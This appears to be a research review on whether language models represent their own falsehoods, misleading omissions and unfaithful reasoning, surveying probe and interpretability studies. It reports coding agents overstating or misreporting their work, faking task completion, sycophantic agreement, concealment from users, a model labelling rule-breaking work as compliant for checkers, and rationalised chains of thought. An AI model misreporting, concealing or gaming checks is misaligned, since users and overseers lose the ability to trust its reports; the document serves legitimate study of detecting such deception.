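| Answers to questions | 0.858–0.870 |
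| Summaries | 0.770–0.838 |
| All responses, asking the observer outright | 0.418–0.728 |

The overall scores are slightly inflated because the share of unsupported responses ranges from 18% to 64% between tasks, so a classifier scores higher just by recognising the task. Response length explains little of the performance, as the best observer's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881 when responses of similar length were compared. Summaries were hardest for every observer, and the classifiers did even worse on summaries from another dataset, with AUROCs of 0.643 to 0.704.

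For the last row of the table, Rathmayr and colleagues asked each observer whether any part of the response lacked support and used the probability of "yes" as the score. With the same model and text, the classifier scored at least 0.166 higher. This could suggest that the observers register more than their answers show. But the classifier had learned from thousands of labelled examples what the annotators count as unsupported, while each observer got one untested question. Llama 3.1 8B scored below chance, which suggests that the question worked poorly for it. The researchers treat these figures as lower bounds.

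The classifier's performance hardly depends on which model wrote the response. Leaving one model's responses out of the training data lowered the AUROC by about 0.02 at most. With the largest observer, the AUROC on GPT-4's responses was 0.811, although the observer had no access to GPT-4's activations.

A probe on a model that only reads a summary can detect unsupported claims even if the model that wrote it registered nothing, because the evidence is in the summary and its source. Probes on the writing model are also hard to interpret, because that model processes its own earlier words as part of the text so far. A signal at the end of a sentence may therefore reflect a judgement that the model formed by rereading the claim after writing it.

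The obvious control is to run an observer model on the same text. The writer's activations are evidence about the writing itself only if they reveal more than the observer's do. Obeso and colleagues found that this advantage was usually small for invented names and citations. Activations from before the sentence would be better evidence, because the writer can't yet be rereading it. At the token before the response, the observers scored about 0.52, as expected of models that hadn't read it yet. A writer about to add something of its own might score higher.

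*A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) describes linear probes that use an observer, though Rathmayr and colleagues knew of no earlier work that did so. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of errors a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On news summaries, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.98. GPT-2 small, a far weaker model from 2019, scored 0.78, so some of the clues the probes use are probably superficial. On a set of artificial contradictions, Gemma-2-9B scored only 0.70 and the 27-billion-parameter version 0.84. Detecting contradictions may take closer reading than detecting additions, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

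### Probing the model that wrote the text

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) studies the RAGTruth responses written by LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Itkin extracted each model's activations for its own responses at four layers and trained classifiers on them to label every token as supported or unsupported. For comparison, he used 33 measurements that don't require access to the model that wrote the response, including whether a word occurs in the source and whether another model classifies the sentence as supported by the source.

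| Input to the classifier | LLaMA-2-7B (AUROC) | Mistral-7B (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, linear probe | 0.543 | 0.574 |
| Activations, network that reads the tokens in sequence | 0.637 | 0.631 |
| 33 outside measurements, same kind of network | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| Activations and outside measurements together | 0.748 | 0.793 |

The linear probes were barely better than guessing, and adding activations to the outside measurements made the results worse. Itkin concludes that the model hallucinates precisely because it does not "know" it is hallucinating.

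Because four layers may not include the right one, Itkin tested all 32 layers of LLaMA-2-7B separately. The best linear probe reached 0.527, even though he chose the layer by its test score, which favours the probe. He also trained networks that learned how to weight the layers, but they weighted all the layers nearly equally and reached 0.562 at best. For this model, reading the wrong layer does not explain the failure, at least for probes that judge one token at a time.

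The real problem may be that the probe judges one token at a time. Suppose annotators mark "safe for children" as unsupported. When the model processes "safe", it hasn't yet written "children", and its activations may contain nothing unusual. The probe is then marked wrong for missing an error the model hasn't made yet. In the observers, averaging over the whole response scored at least 0.07 higher than reading any single token that Rathmayr and colleagues tried. Itkin acknowledges that probes that judge whole responses have reached about 0.87 in other work. The classifier that sorted Llama-2-7B's news summaries with 74% accuracy also used that model's own activations.

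His conclusion is too strong, because although his probes could not identify from the activations *which words* lacked support, the model may still have registered that something in its response did. A good probe score on whole responses wouldn't settle this unless it beat an observer's score on the same text, and Rathmayr and colleagues did not make that comparison. One of their observers, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.888 just by reading, so a model of about that size could probably recognise many of its own unsupported responses on rereading them. It is still unknown whether it registers the lack of support as it writes.

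### When a model reports on its own work

Developers now use models as coding agents, which edit files, run commands and then report what they have done. Such a report is also a summary, and its source is the log of the agent's actions and their results. Suppose an agent repairs the pharmacist's dosage calculator and reports, "All tests pass." The log determines what to expect inside the model:

| What the log shows | How the report relates to it | Signal to expect if the model registered the log |
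|---|---|---|
| Every test passed | Supported | No falsity signal |
| Three tests failed | Contradicted | Falsity signal |
| The agent ran no tests | Unsupported, but possibly true | Support signal marking the claim as unbacked |

When tests have failed, the log meets the contextual criterion for belief that Hollinsworth and colleagues use. It is therefore much more plausible that the model is saying something it knows to be false here than in the sentence about children.

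However, reports that misstate a test result seem to be uncommon. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, analysed 339 false or unsupported claims from real conversations between developers and agents. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, and only 6.2% misreported the outcome of a check.

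Agents typically overstate their work by exaggerating a real success. One agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another tested a plug-in against a stand-in for the real program and told the user that it should start normally, but it froze at the next attempt. These agents may well have believed their reports. Even a report that contradicts the record can be an honest mistake. One agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported a total of 14, which looks like an arithmetic error.

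Yang and colleagues also found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of a separate sample of 435 reports. They did not examine activations. The agents' admissions, like the chatbot's apology about the time in Tokyo, are weak evidence of what the agents knew earlier. The 339 claims include only errors that somebody noticed, so the true proportions may differ.

The researchers then tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find the unfaithful claims in a report by reading it alongside the log. A one-line request caught 60% of them. A more detailed procedure, based on the kinds of error the researchers had found, caught 87% and raised fewer false alarms. A model's judgment of a text clearly depends a good deal on the instructions, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the observers' poor answers on RAGTruth.

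Agents can also take a shortcut and report the job as done, which looks more deliberate. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test in which each task offered a shortcut that would make the work look finished. Most of the 14 agent set-ups never did this in 12 runs, while Codex and Gemini CLI did it twice. User pressure had more effect. When a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted, Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along every time without mentioning the contradiction, whereas Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did. The replies that went along resemble the sycophantic answers about facts, except that the contrary evidence is in the project's files.

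For a few cases, there is evidence from inside the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to contain information about the vector.

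*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes Anthropic using this method on a misreported result. Claude Opus 4.6 received an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a code tool that returned 492. It reported 491 and did not mention the disagreement. The description of its activations indicated that it had computed the answer in advance and was attending to that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported the same explanation.

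Claude may not have known that its report was false, even though the evidence against it was in its context. The number was correct, and if Claude was no longer attending to the tool's output, it may not have registered that the output differed from its number. Claude used its own computation in place of the source, much as a model writing a summary can use a remembered fact.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually get the general theme right but sometimes include invented details, such as a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. If the descriptions are accurate, a case in The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* looks more like a lie. Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule and labelled its work as compliant, and the descriptions presented the label as a signal to possible checkers.

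A controlled experiment could keep the report fixed and vary the log. Researchers would collect cases in which an agent itself writes "All tests pass", some after a log with failures and some after a clean one, and apply a probe trained on other kinds of falsehood to the agent's activations as it writes. They would also need to apply the probe to a model that only reads the same transcripts, to find out whether the agent's activations reveal anything that the reader's do not.

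## Can a true but misleading statement be represented as false?

"No patient died in the first week" is true, so a model that has read the trial report correctly should not represent it as false. The pharmacist's conclusion that nobody died is false, but like Bronston's denial, it appears nowhere in the text.

A model that misleads her on purpose would have to represent the omitted fact, the three deaths, in its activations as it writes. But so would a model that is about to report the deaths in its next sentence, so finding them there shows only that the model has processed the report. Like Bronston, the deceiving model would also have to foresee her inference and represent it as wrong, which is the closest thing to a falsity signal that a misleading truth could have. But a careful writer also foresees that misunderstanding, in order to prevent it. A plan to conceal the deaths would distinguish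 the deceiver from the careful writer, but even withholding a fact can be innocent, for instance if she asked for a one-line summary. Strong evidence of deliberate misleading would therefore combine representations of the deaths, her mistaken inference and the plan to conceal the deaths in one reply.

### Berger's experiments

Smith and colleagues claim that a detector for falsehoods a model tells knowingly would catch all strategic deception. Berger disputes this claim and tests it on three small chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

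Berger picked 105 of the true and false statements that Azaria and Mitchell had collected, wrote a question for each, and added answers by hand so that every question had an honest answer, a lie, and an answer that misleads without being false. Removing eight unsuitable items left 97. For the question of what industry Broadcom operates in, the honest answer is semiconductors, the lie is energy, and the misleading truth is "Broadcom originally manufactured LEDs."

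In the first experiment, Berger told the models to deceive without lying and had them choose one of the three answers. With two worked examples in the prompt, Gemma chose the misleading truth for 74 of the 97 questions and Llama for 67, compared with about 32 expected by chance. Without examples, the numbers fell to 50 and 34. Mistral mostly chose the honest answer with or without examples. Gemma and Llama can evidently tell the three kinds of answer apart, but they could have done so by elimination, picking the option that was neither the right answer nor a wrong one. Berger also concedes that the models may simply have been reacting to cues in the prompt.

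The second experiment used truth probes. Berger trained a small classifier on the output of each attention head at the end of each of 6,217 other statements, kept the ten most informative heads, and trained the final probe on those. Berger trained one version on bare statements and another on short dialogues in which a user asks a question and the assistant replies with the statement. Berger then ran all the prepared answers through the models in the format each probe was trained on and counted how often the probe classified an answer as false.

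| Model | Probe trained on | Lies flagged | Misleading truths flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Bare statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral | Bare statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral | Dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma | Bare statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |

All three probes trained on bare statements caught lies significantly more often than misleading truths, which supports Berger's objection to lie detectors. Of the probes trained on dialogues, only Gemma's did. Berger suggests that training on dialogues may teach a probe to detect deceptiveness as well as falsity.

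Every probe also flagged misleading truths far more often than honest answers. If true sentences leave no falsity signal, the two rates should be about the same, so these models may represent misleading truths as false after all.

The bare-statement results can't show that models represent misleading statements as false, because those statements were presented without the questions they answer. Without a question, "Broadcom originally manufactured LEDs" is just a sentence about a company's history. Llama's probe flagged 54% of such sentences, but the false impression they give in a conversation is very unlikely to be the reason. Some of the facts are obscure, and two-class probes are unreliable on statements about facts the model hasn't learned. Berger also wrote all the misleading answers by hand, so their phrasing may differ from that of the training statements.

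With the dialogue probes, the trouble is that some of the misleading answers change the subject. Asked what a hippopotamus eats, the assistant replies that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras. In the training dialogues, every true reply answered the question before it. The probe may therefore have learned whether a reply matches the answer the model expects, in which case it would flag a lie and an irrelevant remark alike. Mistral's results fit this explanation better than they fit falsity, since a probe for falsity should not flag true sentences more often than false ones. (Mistral's dialogue probe was also poor at its original task, with an accuracy of 61% on ordinary statements.)

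The models in this experiment only read the answers and did not choose them, so their activations could not contain a plan to conceal anything. At best, a high score would mean that a model recognises a misleading answer when it reads one.

Two further comparisons would help. The first would use true replies that change the subject without suggesting anything false, such as telling the person who asks about the hippopotamus's diet that the animal can weigh more than a tonne. If a probe flags these as often as misleading replies, it is detecting irrelevance. The second would keep the question and the reply fixed and vary the facts. The pharmacist asks whether anyone died, and the model replies that no patient died in the first week. In one version the model has been given a report with three deaths in the second week, and in the other a report with no deaths. The reply is true and equally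 evasive in both versions, but it suggests something false only in the first.

### Training probes on omissions

If probes trained on falsehoods miss misleading truths, an obvious remedy is to train them on other kinds of deception. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tried this with DolusChat, a collection of about 65,000 scenarios. Each one gives an assistant a sensitive fact and pairs a truthful reply with a reply that fabricates, omits or exaggerates something. They trained linear probes on one type of deception at a time, on all three together, or on none of them, using only the standard examples from Liars' Bench. They then tested the probes on four kinds of lie from that benchmark, at two depths in the model. This table lists which training data worked best:

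| Lies in the test | One fifth of the way through the model | Two thirds of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | Exaggeration | Fabrication |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | Standard examples only | Standard examples only |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | Fabrication | Omission |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | Omission | Omission |

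No type of training data was best throughout, and the mixture of all three was never best. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, so some of these differences may be noise. More importantly for misleading truths, they varied the type of deception only in the training data. Their test sets contain no omissions, so the table can't show whether a probe trained on omissions detects omissions.

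Examples of omission helped consistently only on denials of hazardous knowledge, perhaps because a model that falsely denies knowing something is withholding it. But Al Zami and colleagues turned an inverted ranking into a good one on this same test by reading a different layer, so it's risky to draw conclusions from two depths.

The mixture's failure seems to conflict with the good results that both Ying and colleagues and Hollinsworth and colleagues got by pooling many kinds of falsehood. But Moustafa and colleagues used only 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a tiny fraction of what Hollinsworth and colleagues had. If the mixture was no larger than that, it held only a few hundred examples of each type. Mixing types of deception may well work with enough data, but none of these experiments tests that approach on misleading truths.

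### Probes aimed at one type of deception

Another approach is to keep the training statements the same and change the instruction before them. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to be honest or dishonest, presented plain factual statements as its reply, and trained probes to tell the two instructions apart. They discarded the last five tokens of each reply so that the probes would be less likely to learn whether the statement turned out to be true. They wrote instructions for 16 types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including overt lies, partial truths, concealment and evasion.

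Over 2,000 probes with different settings, the choice of instruction accounted for 71% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer for 3%. The researchers then tested the probes for Gemma-2-9B on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies:

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instruction | 0.689 |
| The single probe that did best on separate validation data | 0.721 |
| The best deception-type probe for each test set, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

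The last figure is optimistic because the probe was chosen using the test results. But chance alone doesn't explain which probe did best. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a test set, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance. They also had the model produce examples of each of the 16 types of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 types, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

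Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which type of deception worries them and use a probe made for it. This is reasonable advice, but their results provide little evidence about misleading truths. The partial-truth probe was trained on the same plain statements as the overt-lie probe, with a different instruction in front, and none of them was a partial truth. They also made the test examples for each type by instructing the model, though with different wording. When the evasion probe scores 0.999 on evasive replies, it may be detecting that the model was told to be evasive.

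The probes' scores for partial truth and concealment clustered with those for overt lies, while their scores for evasion clustered with those for exaggeration and white lies, so the clusters don't neatly separate lying from misleading. This could mean a model represents an intention to deceive in much the same way whether or not it will use a false sentence. The clusters could also reflect similarities between the instructions.

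### What the listener will believe

Berger proposes training one probe for what a model represents as true and another for what it represents the user as believing, and using them to flag replies that the model predicts will give the user a false belief.

There is some evidence that models represent other people's beliefs. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B were given false-belief stories. In the classic story, Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. Linear probes on the attention heads could detect a character's mistaken belief separately from what the reader knows. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions changed the models' answers, even on tasks the probes had not been trained on.

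These signals may not be specific to beliefs. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied mainly Qwen2.5-14B and found a group of attention heads in its middle layers that track whether a representation, such as a person's belief or an out-of-date photograph, differs from the current state of the world. Heads in later layers then retrieve the answer. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also does something special for beliefs. If it doesn't, a detector built on this signal would flag a model whenever it honestly explained that a printed bus timetable was out of date.

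One of the controls in *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) is a story about such a timetable. The paper presents evidence that language models integrate reasoning about minds with pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a remark implies. A deliberately misleading model would need to connect the two, because it has to predict what the pharmacist will conclude from "no patient died in the first week".

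But the pharmacist forms her belief only when she reads the summary, whereas Maxi's belief already exists when the model answers a question about it, and the story supplies everything needed to work it out. The pharmacist might also have been mistaken beforehand, so a detector would have to show that the reply changed what the model expects her to believe. The Maxi experiments use questions about characters in stories and do not connect these signals to a misleading reply by the model itself.

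### Misleading replies that nobody asked for

So far, researchers have either written the misleading statements themselves or told a model to deceive. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) separated instructed deception from spontaneous deception. They trained a linear probe on DolusChat and tested it on replies that Llama models had written to similar scenarios. The probe did very well overall, with an AUROC of 0.94 on the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 on the 70-billion-parameter model. But more than 90% of the deceptive replies came from prompts with an added instruction to deceive.

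The probe was nearly useless for detecting spontaneous deceptions, which the model produced without following an instruction. The researchers compared each deceptive reply with a truthful reply to the same scenario. The probe scored the deceptive one higher in 90 to 100% of pairs when the model had followed an instruction, but in only 53 to 72% when it had not. At the usual threshold, it flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous deceptions and 2% of the larger one's.

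The researchers don't take this as strong evidence that the probe is broken. The replies it missed mislead by omission, euphemism, selective framing or invented detail, and several reveal the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply does. In one scenario, both replies disclose in nearly the same words that shipments of disguised explosives had passed a checkpoint. The probe gave both a score of 0.09, and here the label seems more doubtful than the score. Other replies contain plain falsehoods, such as a claim that a food programme is meeting 82% of its commitments, a figure the model apparently made up. The 2% and 9% therefore don't measure how often the probe detects misleading truths, although we would expect a falsity probe to miss them.

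The same study includes a clearer case of omission. The researchers trained the smaller Llama with a simulated rater that preferred deceptive replies unless the probe flagged them. Afterwards, the model often played down problems or changed the subject. In one scenario, its instructions mentioned that a museum's prized Ming vase was probably a counterfeit. When the curator asked whether the collection was ready for a gala, the model replied that preparations were going smoothly and mentioned a new desk. The training replies included omissions, so this doesn't show that the model started omitting things because the probe misses omissions.

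Agents also leave things out without being told to. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave nine models 477 everyday tasks, such as tidying an inbox or returning a purchase, and put them under some kind of pressure. A judge model compared each agent's report with the log. Of the 414 deceptive runs it could classify, 343 contained an explicit false claim, 69 concealed a known fact, and 2 used evasive wording. In one case of concealment, a user wanted some songs added to a playlist and others removed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the additions, abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility, and reported only the additions.

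Zhang and colleagues trained separate probes for false claims, concealment and evasive wording. The probe for false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979 on real runs, and all three together reached 0.943. However, the combined test had only two more deceptive runs than the test for false claims alone (39 versus 37), so it hardly tested concealment. The activations also came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts, so they can't show whether the agent planned an omission.

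The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a safety report that Anthropic published in 2025, includes internal evidence from a case where the model left something out. During training, an early version of the model searched for news about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. An automated tester supplied fake articles about Anthropic closing its interpretability team in a scandal. The model had been told that the user would not see the search results. It mentioned neither the closure nor the scandal, and cheerfully described progress in the field.

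Anthropic examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder. Before the reply, a feature that the researchers interpret as "holding back one's true thoughts" was active, and a "fake explanations" feature became active as the reply went on. Anthropic concludes that the model internally regarded its silence as concealment or deception. Nobody had told the model to mislead the user, so its behavior is closer to the pharmacist's case than anything in Berger's experiments is.

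The model falsely presented its prior knowledge as what it had just found, so this isn't a clean case of a misleading truth. Features for recognising and ignoring planted instructions were also active, and Anthropic thinks training to resist such attacks probably caused the behaviour. If the model classified the articles as fake, it did not predict that its answer would give the user a false belief about the interpretability team, only about what the search had returned.

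Anthropic found the same "holding back" pattern in several other training transcripts. In one, the model ignored a planted instruction to write in capital letters and didn't mention it, which isn't really deception. The feature may therefore indicate only that the model is leaving something out, which every honest summary also does.

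## Does a model know when its stated reasoning is not its real reasoning?

A pharmacist asks what dose to give a patient who weighs 80 kg, and mentions that she was expecting 40 mg. The model replies that 0.5 mg per kg is within the recommended range, that 80 × 0.5 is 40, and that she should give 40 mg. All of this is true, but the reply falsely implies that the calculation led the model to 40 mg. Without her remark, the model would have picked 0.75 mg per kg, also within the range, and recommended 60 mg.

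As with Bronston's answer, no sentence in the reply is false, so a truth probe applied line by line should detect no falsehood. The model would know the implied claim is false only if it represented both that her remark determined the dose and that its reply gives a different reason.

The model would also have to be claiming that its stated reasoning led to its answer. Many current models write a long working text, called a chain of thought, before they reply. Developers mostly train this text for the answers it leads to, and a model can write a line of it without claiming anything about where the answer came from. If the model tells the pharmacist "I based this on the patient's weight", it does make such a claim.

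### What models leave out when they follow a hint

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions with the options rearranged so that the right answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose (A), but their explanations never mentioned the order. When this led them to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for it.

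Yanda Chen and colleagues tested newer models in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open models, with hints that always pointed to a wrong option. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Young then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning text relied on the hint, and compared its verdicts with those of a keyword search backed by three other judge models.

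| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the keyword method |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 54% | 97% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79% | 88% |

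The rate, as judged by Claude, ranged from 40% to 90% across models and had no clear relation to their size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost double its earlier figure, but Young's hints were more explicit, so the increase doesn't show that models have become more open.

The second row shows how much the result depends on the definition. The keyword method counted any mention of what the professor believes, while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on that belief. Many texts apparently mentioned the professor and then argued for the answer on other grounds. A reader of such a text knows about the hint but may still misunderstand what decided the answer.

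Young also searched the working text and the final reply separately. On average, the hint appeared in about 88% of the working texts and 29% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it appeared in 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. But a reply may leave out the hint simply because it is short and leaves out most of the working. The suspicious cases are those where the working text states that the model will follow the professor, but the reply justifies the answer by chemistry alone. In these cases the real reason is in the model's context, which is the kind of evidence of belief that Hollinsworth and colleagues accept.

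Few comparable faithfulness figures exist for the newest commercial models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't report results systematically in its safety reports.

### Settling on an answer early

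A model's reasoning could also be unfaithful because the model had settled on its answer before writing the reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They cut the reasoning off at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways: applying a probe to the activations up to that point, making the model answer immediately, and having a second model report whether the text so far revealed an answer.

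On a set of questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the second model could tell the answer from the text. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started low and improved more or less together. The researchers measured how much the probe's rate of improvement in accuracy over the text differed from the second model's, where 0 means that both improved at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, which scored 0.435 and 0.227. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also finds that a task's difficulty influences how much the written reasoning affects the answer.

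In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to the recall questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. In its response to a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative", but an early answer doesn't make the later text false. Someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 can still check it by adding seven eights, and the sum is a good reason to believe the answer. The probe's confidence also measures how predictable the model's answer is, so a confident probe doesn't show that the model represents itself as certain.

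The stated reasoning would be false if it expressed doubts that the model didn't have. Boppana and colleagues counted the steps in which DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% in the others. Such steps therefore usually seem to reflect real uncertainty, though some occur even when the probe is confident. The researchers explain the pattern with Grice's maxims. Training that rewards right answers favours relevant and well-supported text, but does little to make it brief or clear. On this view, a model that goes through the options three times breaks the maxim of quantity, by saying more than it needs to, but not the maxim of quality, which forbids saying what one believes to be false.

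In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether an early answer shapes the reasoning that follows. They gave five small chat models questions with two possible answers and recorded the activations just before the reasoning began. The difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" answers gave a direction that predicted the final answer. Its AUROC was about 0.99 or higher for spotting anachronisms, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logic problems, where several of the models needed the written steps to do well.

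Pushing the activations along this direction while the model was writing often reversed its answer, and the reasoning then changed too. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to defend the claim that a sentence about him was plausible. In other cases the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report similar results for a model's decision to use a tool. When they reversed the decision, the reasoning often defended the new one.

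The sentence about Messi is an ordinary factual falsehood, so a truth probe could test whether the model represents it as false, but Cox and colleagues did not apply one. They also point out that their direction may represent a general idea such as "plausible" rather than "my answer is yes". In that case, the push may have led the model to represent the invented premise as true. They had little success reversing the answers of the one reasoning model they tried.

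### Probes for rationalised answers

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to detect whether a hint had changed a model's answer. They asked three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint for each option in turn. They labelled a response "aligned" if the model gave the hinted answer both with and without the hint, and "motivated" if it gave that answer only with the hint. They kept only responses whose reasoning did not mention the hint.

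Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes could tell motivated responses from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole text. Probes that read the activations at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. But the probes had been trained on thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5-nano had only a description of the task. When the probes also had to recognise cases where the model would resist the hint, their AUROCs before any reasoning ranged from 0.65 to 0.82.

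A separate set of probes predicted which option the hint had named. In one test on Qwen, their accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to chance in the middle, and returned to 95% near the end. So the model had information about the hint as it approached its answer, although its stated reasoning never mentioned the hint. But the probes could also identify the hinted option when the model didn't follow the hint, so the information can be present without deciding the answer.

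The main result has another possible explanation. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right without a hint. When the hint names the option the model would choose anyway, the hint is right 80% of the time. When the hint names one of the other three options, it is right only if the model would have been wrong and the hint happens to name the correct option. The probability of that is 0.2 × 1/3, or about 7%. If the model follows right and wrong hints equally often, nearly all its motivated answers are wrong and most of its aligned answers are right. A probe that detected wrong answers, or questions the model found hard, could then separate the two groups without detecting the hint's influence.

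Mirtaheri and Belkin do not establish which features their probes use or whether those features affect the answer. Even a perfect detector of the hint's influence would show only that the hint affected the answer, and the model might still represent its explanation as true.

### Calculations traced inside Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives more detail about a few cases, because Anthropic's researchers traced which features led Claude 3.5 Haiku to write particular numbers.

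| Problem | What Claude wrote | What the trace indicated |
|---|---|---|
| A problem that requires √0.64 | The steps of the calculation | It did compute the square root of 64 |
| A problem that requires cos(23423) | That it had used a calculator | No sign of any calculation |
| The same problem, after the user suggested that the final answer was 4 | That the cosine was 0.8, which it then multiplied by 5 | It had divided the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8 |
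| 36 + 59, followed by a question about its method | That it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens | One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit |

The researchers checked the third case by changing the user's suggestion. Claude's reasoning then arrived at whatever answer the user had named. When they did the same with the square root, Claude still computed 8. Suppressing the features for "4" and "divide by 5" also made Claude less likely to write 0.8.

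Claude had no calculator, so its claim to have used one was false. The trace contains nothing that corresponds to the claim, but this absence does not show that Claude represented the claim as false. To do so, Claude would have to represent that it had no calculator or that it was guessing, and the researchers report no such feature in this case. They describe the behaviour as bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense.

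Working backwards from the hint is a better candidate for a known falsehood, because the real cause of the 0.8 is active inside the model. But Claude could use the number 4 without representing the fact that it was using it. Similarly, people who hear a high number before they estimate a price tend to guess higher, usually without realising that the number affected them. The features in the trace represent numbers and a division, but none of them represents the written calculation as a pretence.

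Such a feature could exist without appearing in the trace. The researchers get a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their method can't show why Claude attended to the user's suggestion.

The addition is the clearest example of a false account of a correct answer. The arithmetic Claude wrote was correct, including the sum of 95, but its claim about how it had found the sum was wrong. According to the researchers, a model learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text and learns to add by a separate process, so nothing guarantees that the two will match. If that is right, Claude had no information that contradicted its account, and the account was an honest mistake.

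### Can models report what influenced them?

Whether a model can know that its explanation is unfaithful depends partly on whether it has any access to the causes of its own answers. Researchers test this by adding a pattern of activity that represents a concept to a model's activations, then asking the model about its internal state. Models can answer accurately in some circumstances, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), but they may also make up claims about themselves. Shkolnikov's models did this when they named secret choices they had never made.

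In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers fixed the first turn of a conversation, injected a concept while the model processed that turn, and removed the injection before asking their question. The transcript was the same whether or not they injected anything, so the text held no clues about the injection. With some prompts, the model's replies still carried information about whether a concept had been injected and which one. The researchers propose that the injected pattern persists and the model later processes it like any other content, without any special faculty for monitoring itself.

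*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses four conditions for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, not be inferred from the model's own earlier text, and draw on a representation of the state itself. "The professor's opinion swayed me" can be accurate and still fail the last condition, because a model could guess the opinion's effect from the prompt, as any reader could, without representing its own state. A model may therefore acknowledge a hint without having any insight into its own processing. If it fails to acknowledge the hint, it may be unaware of the hint's influence rather than hiding it.

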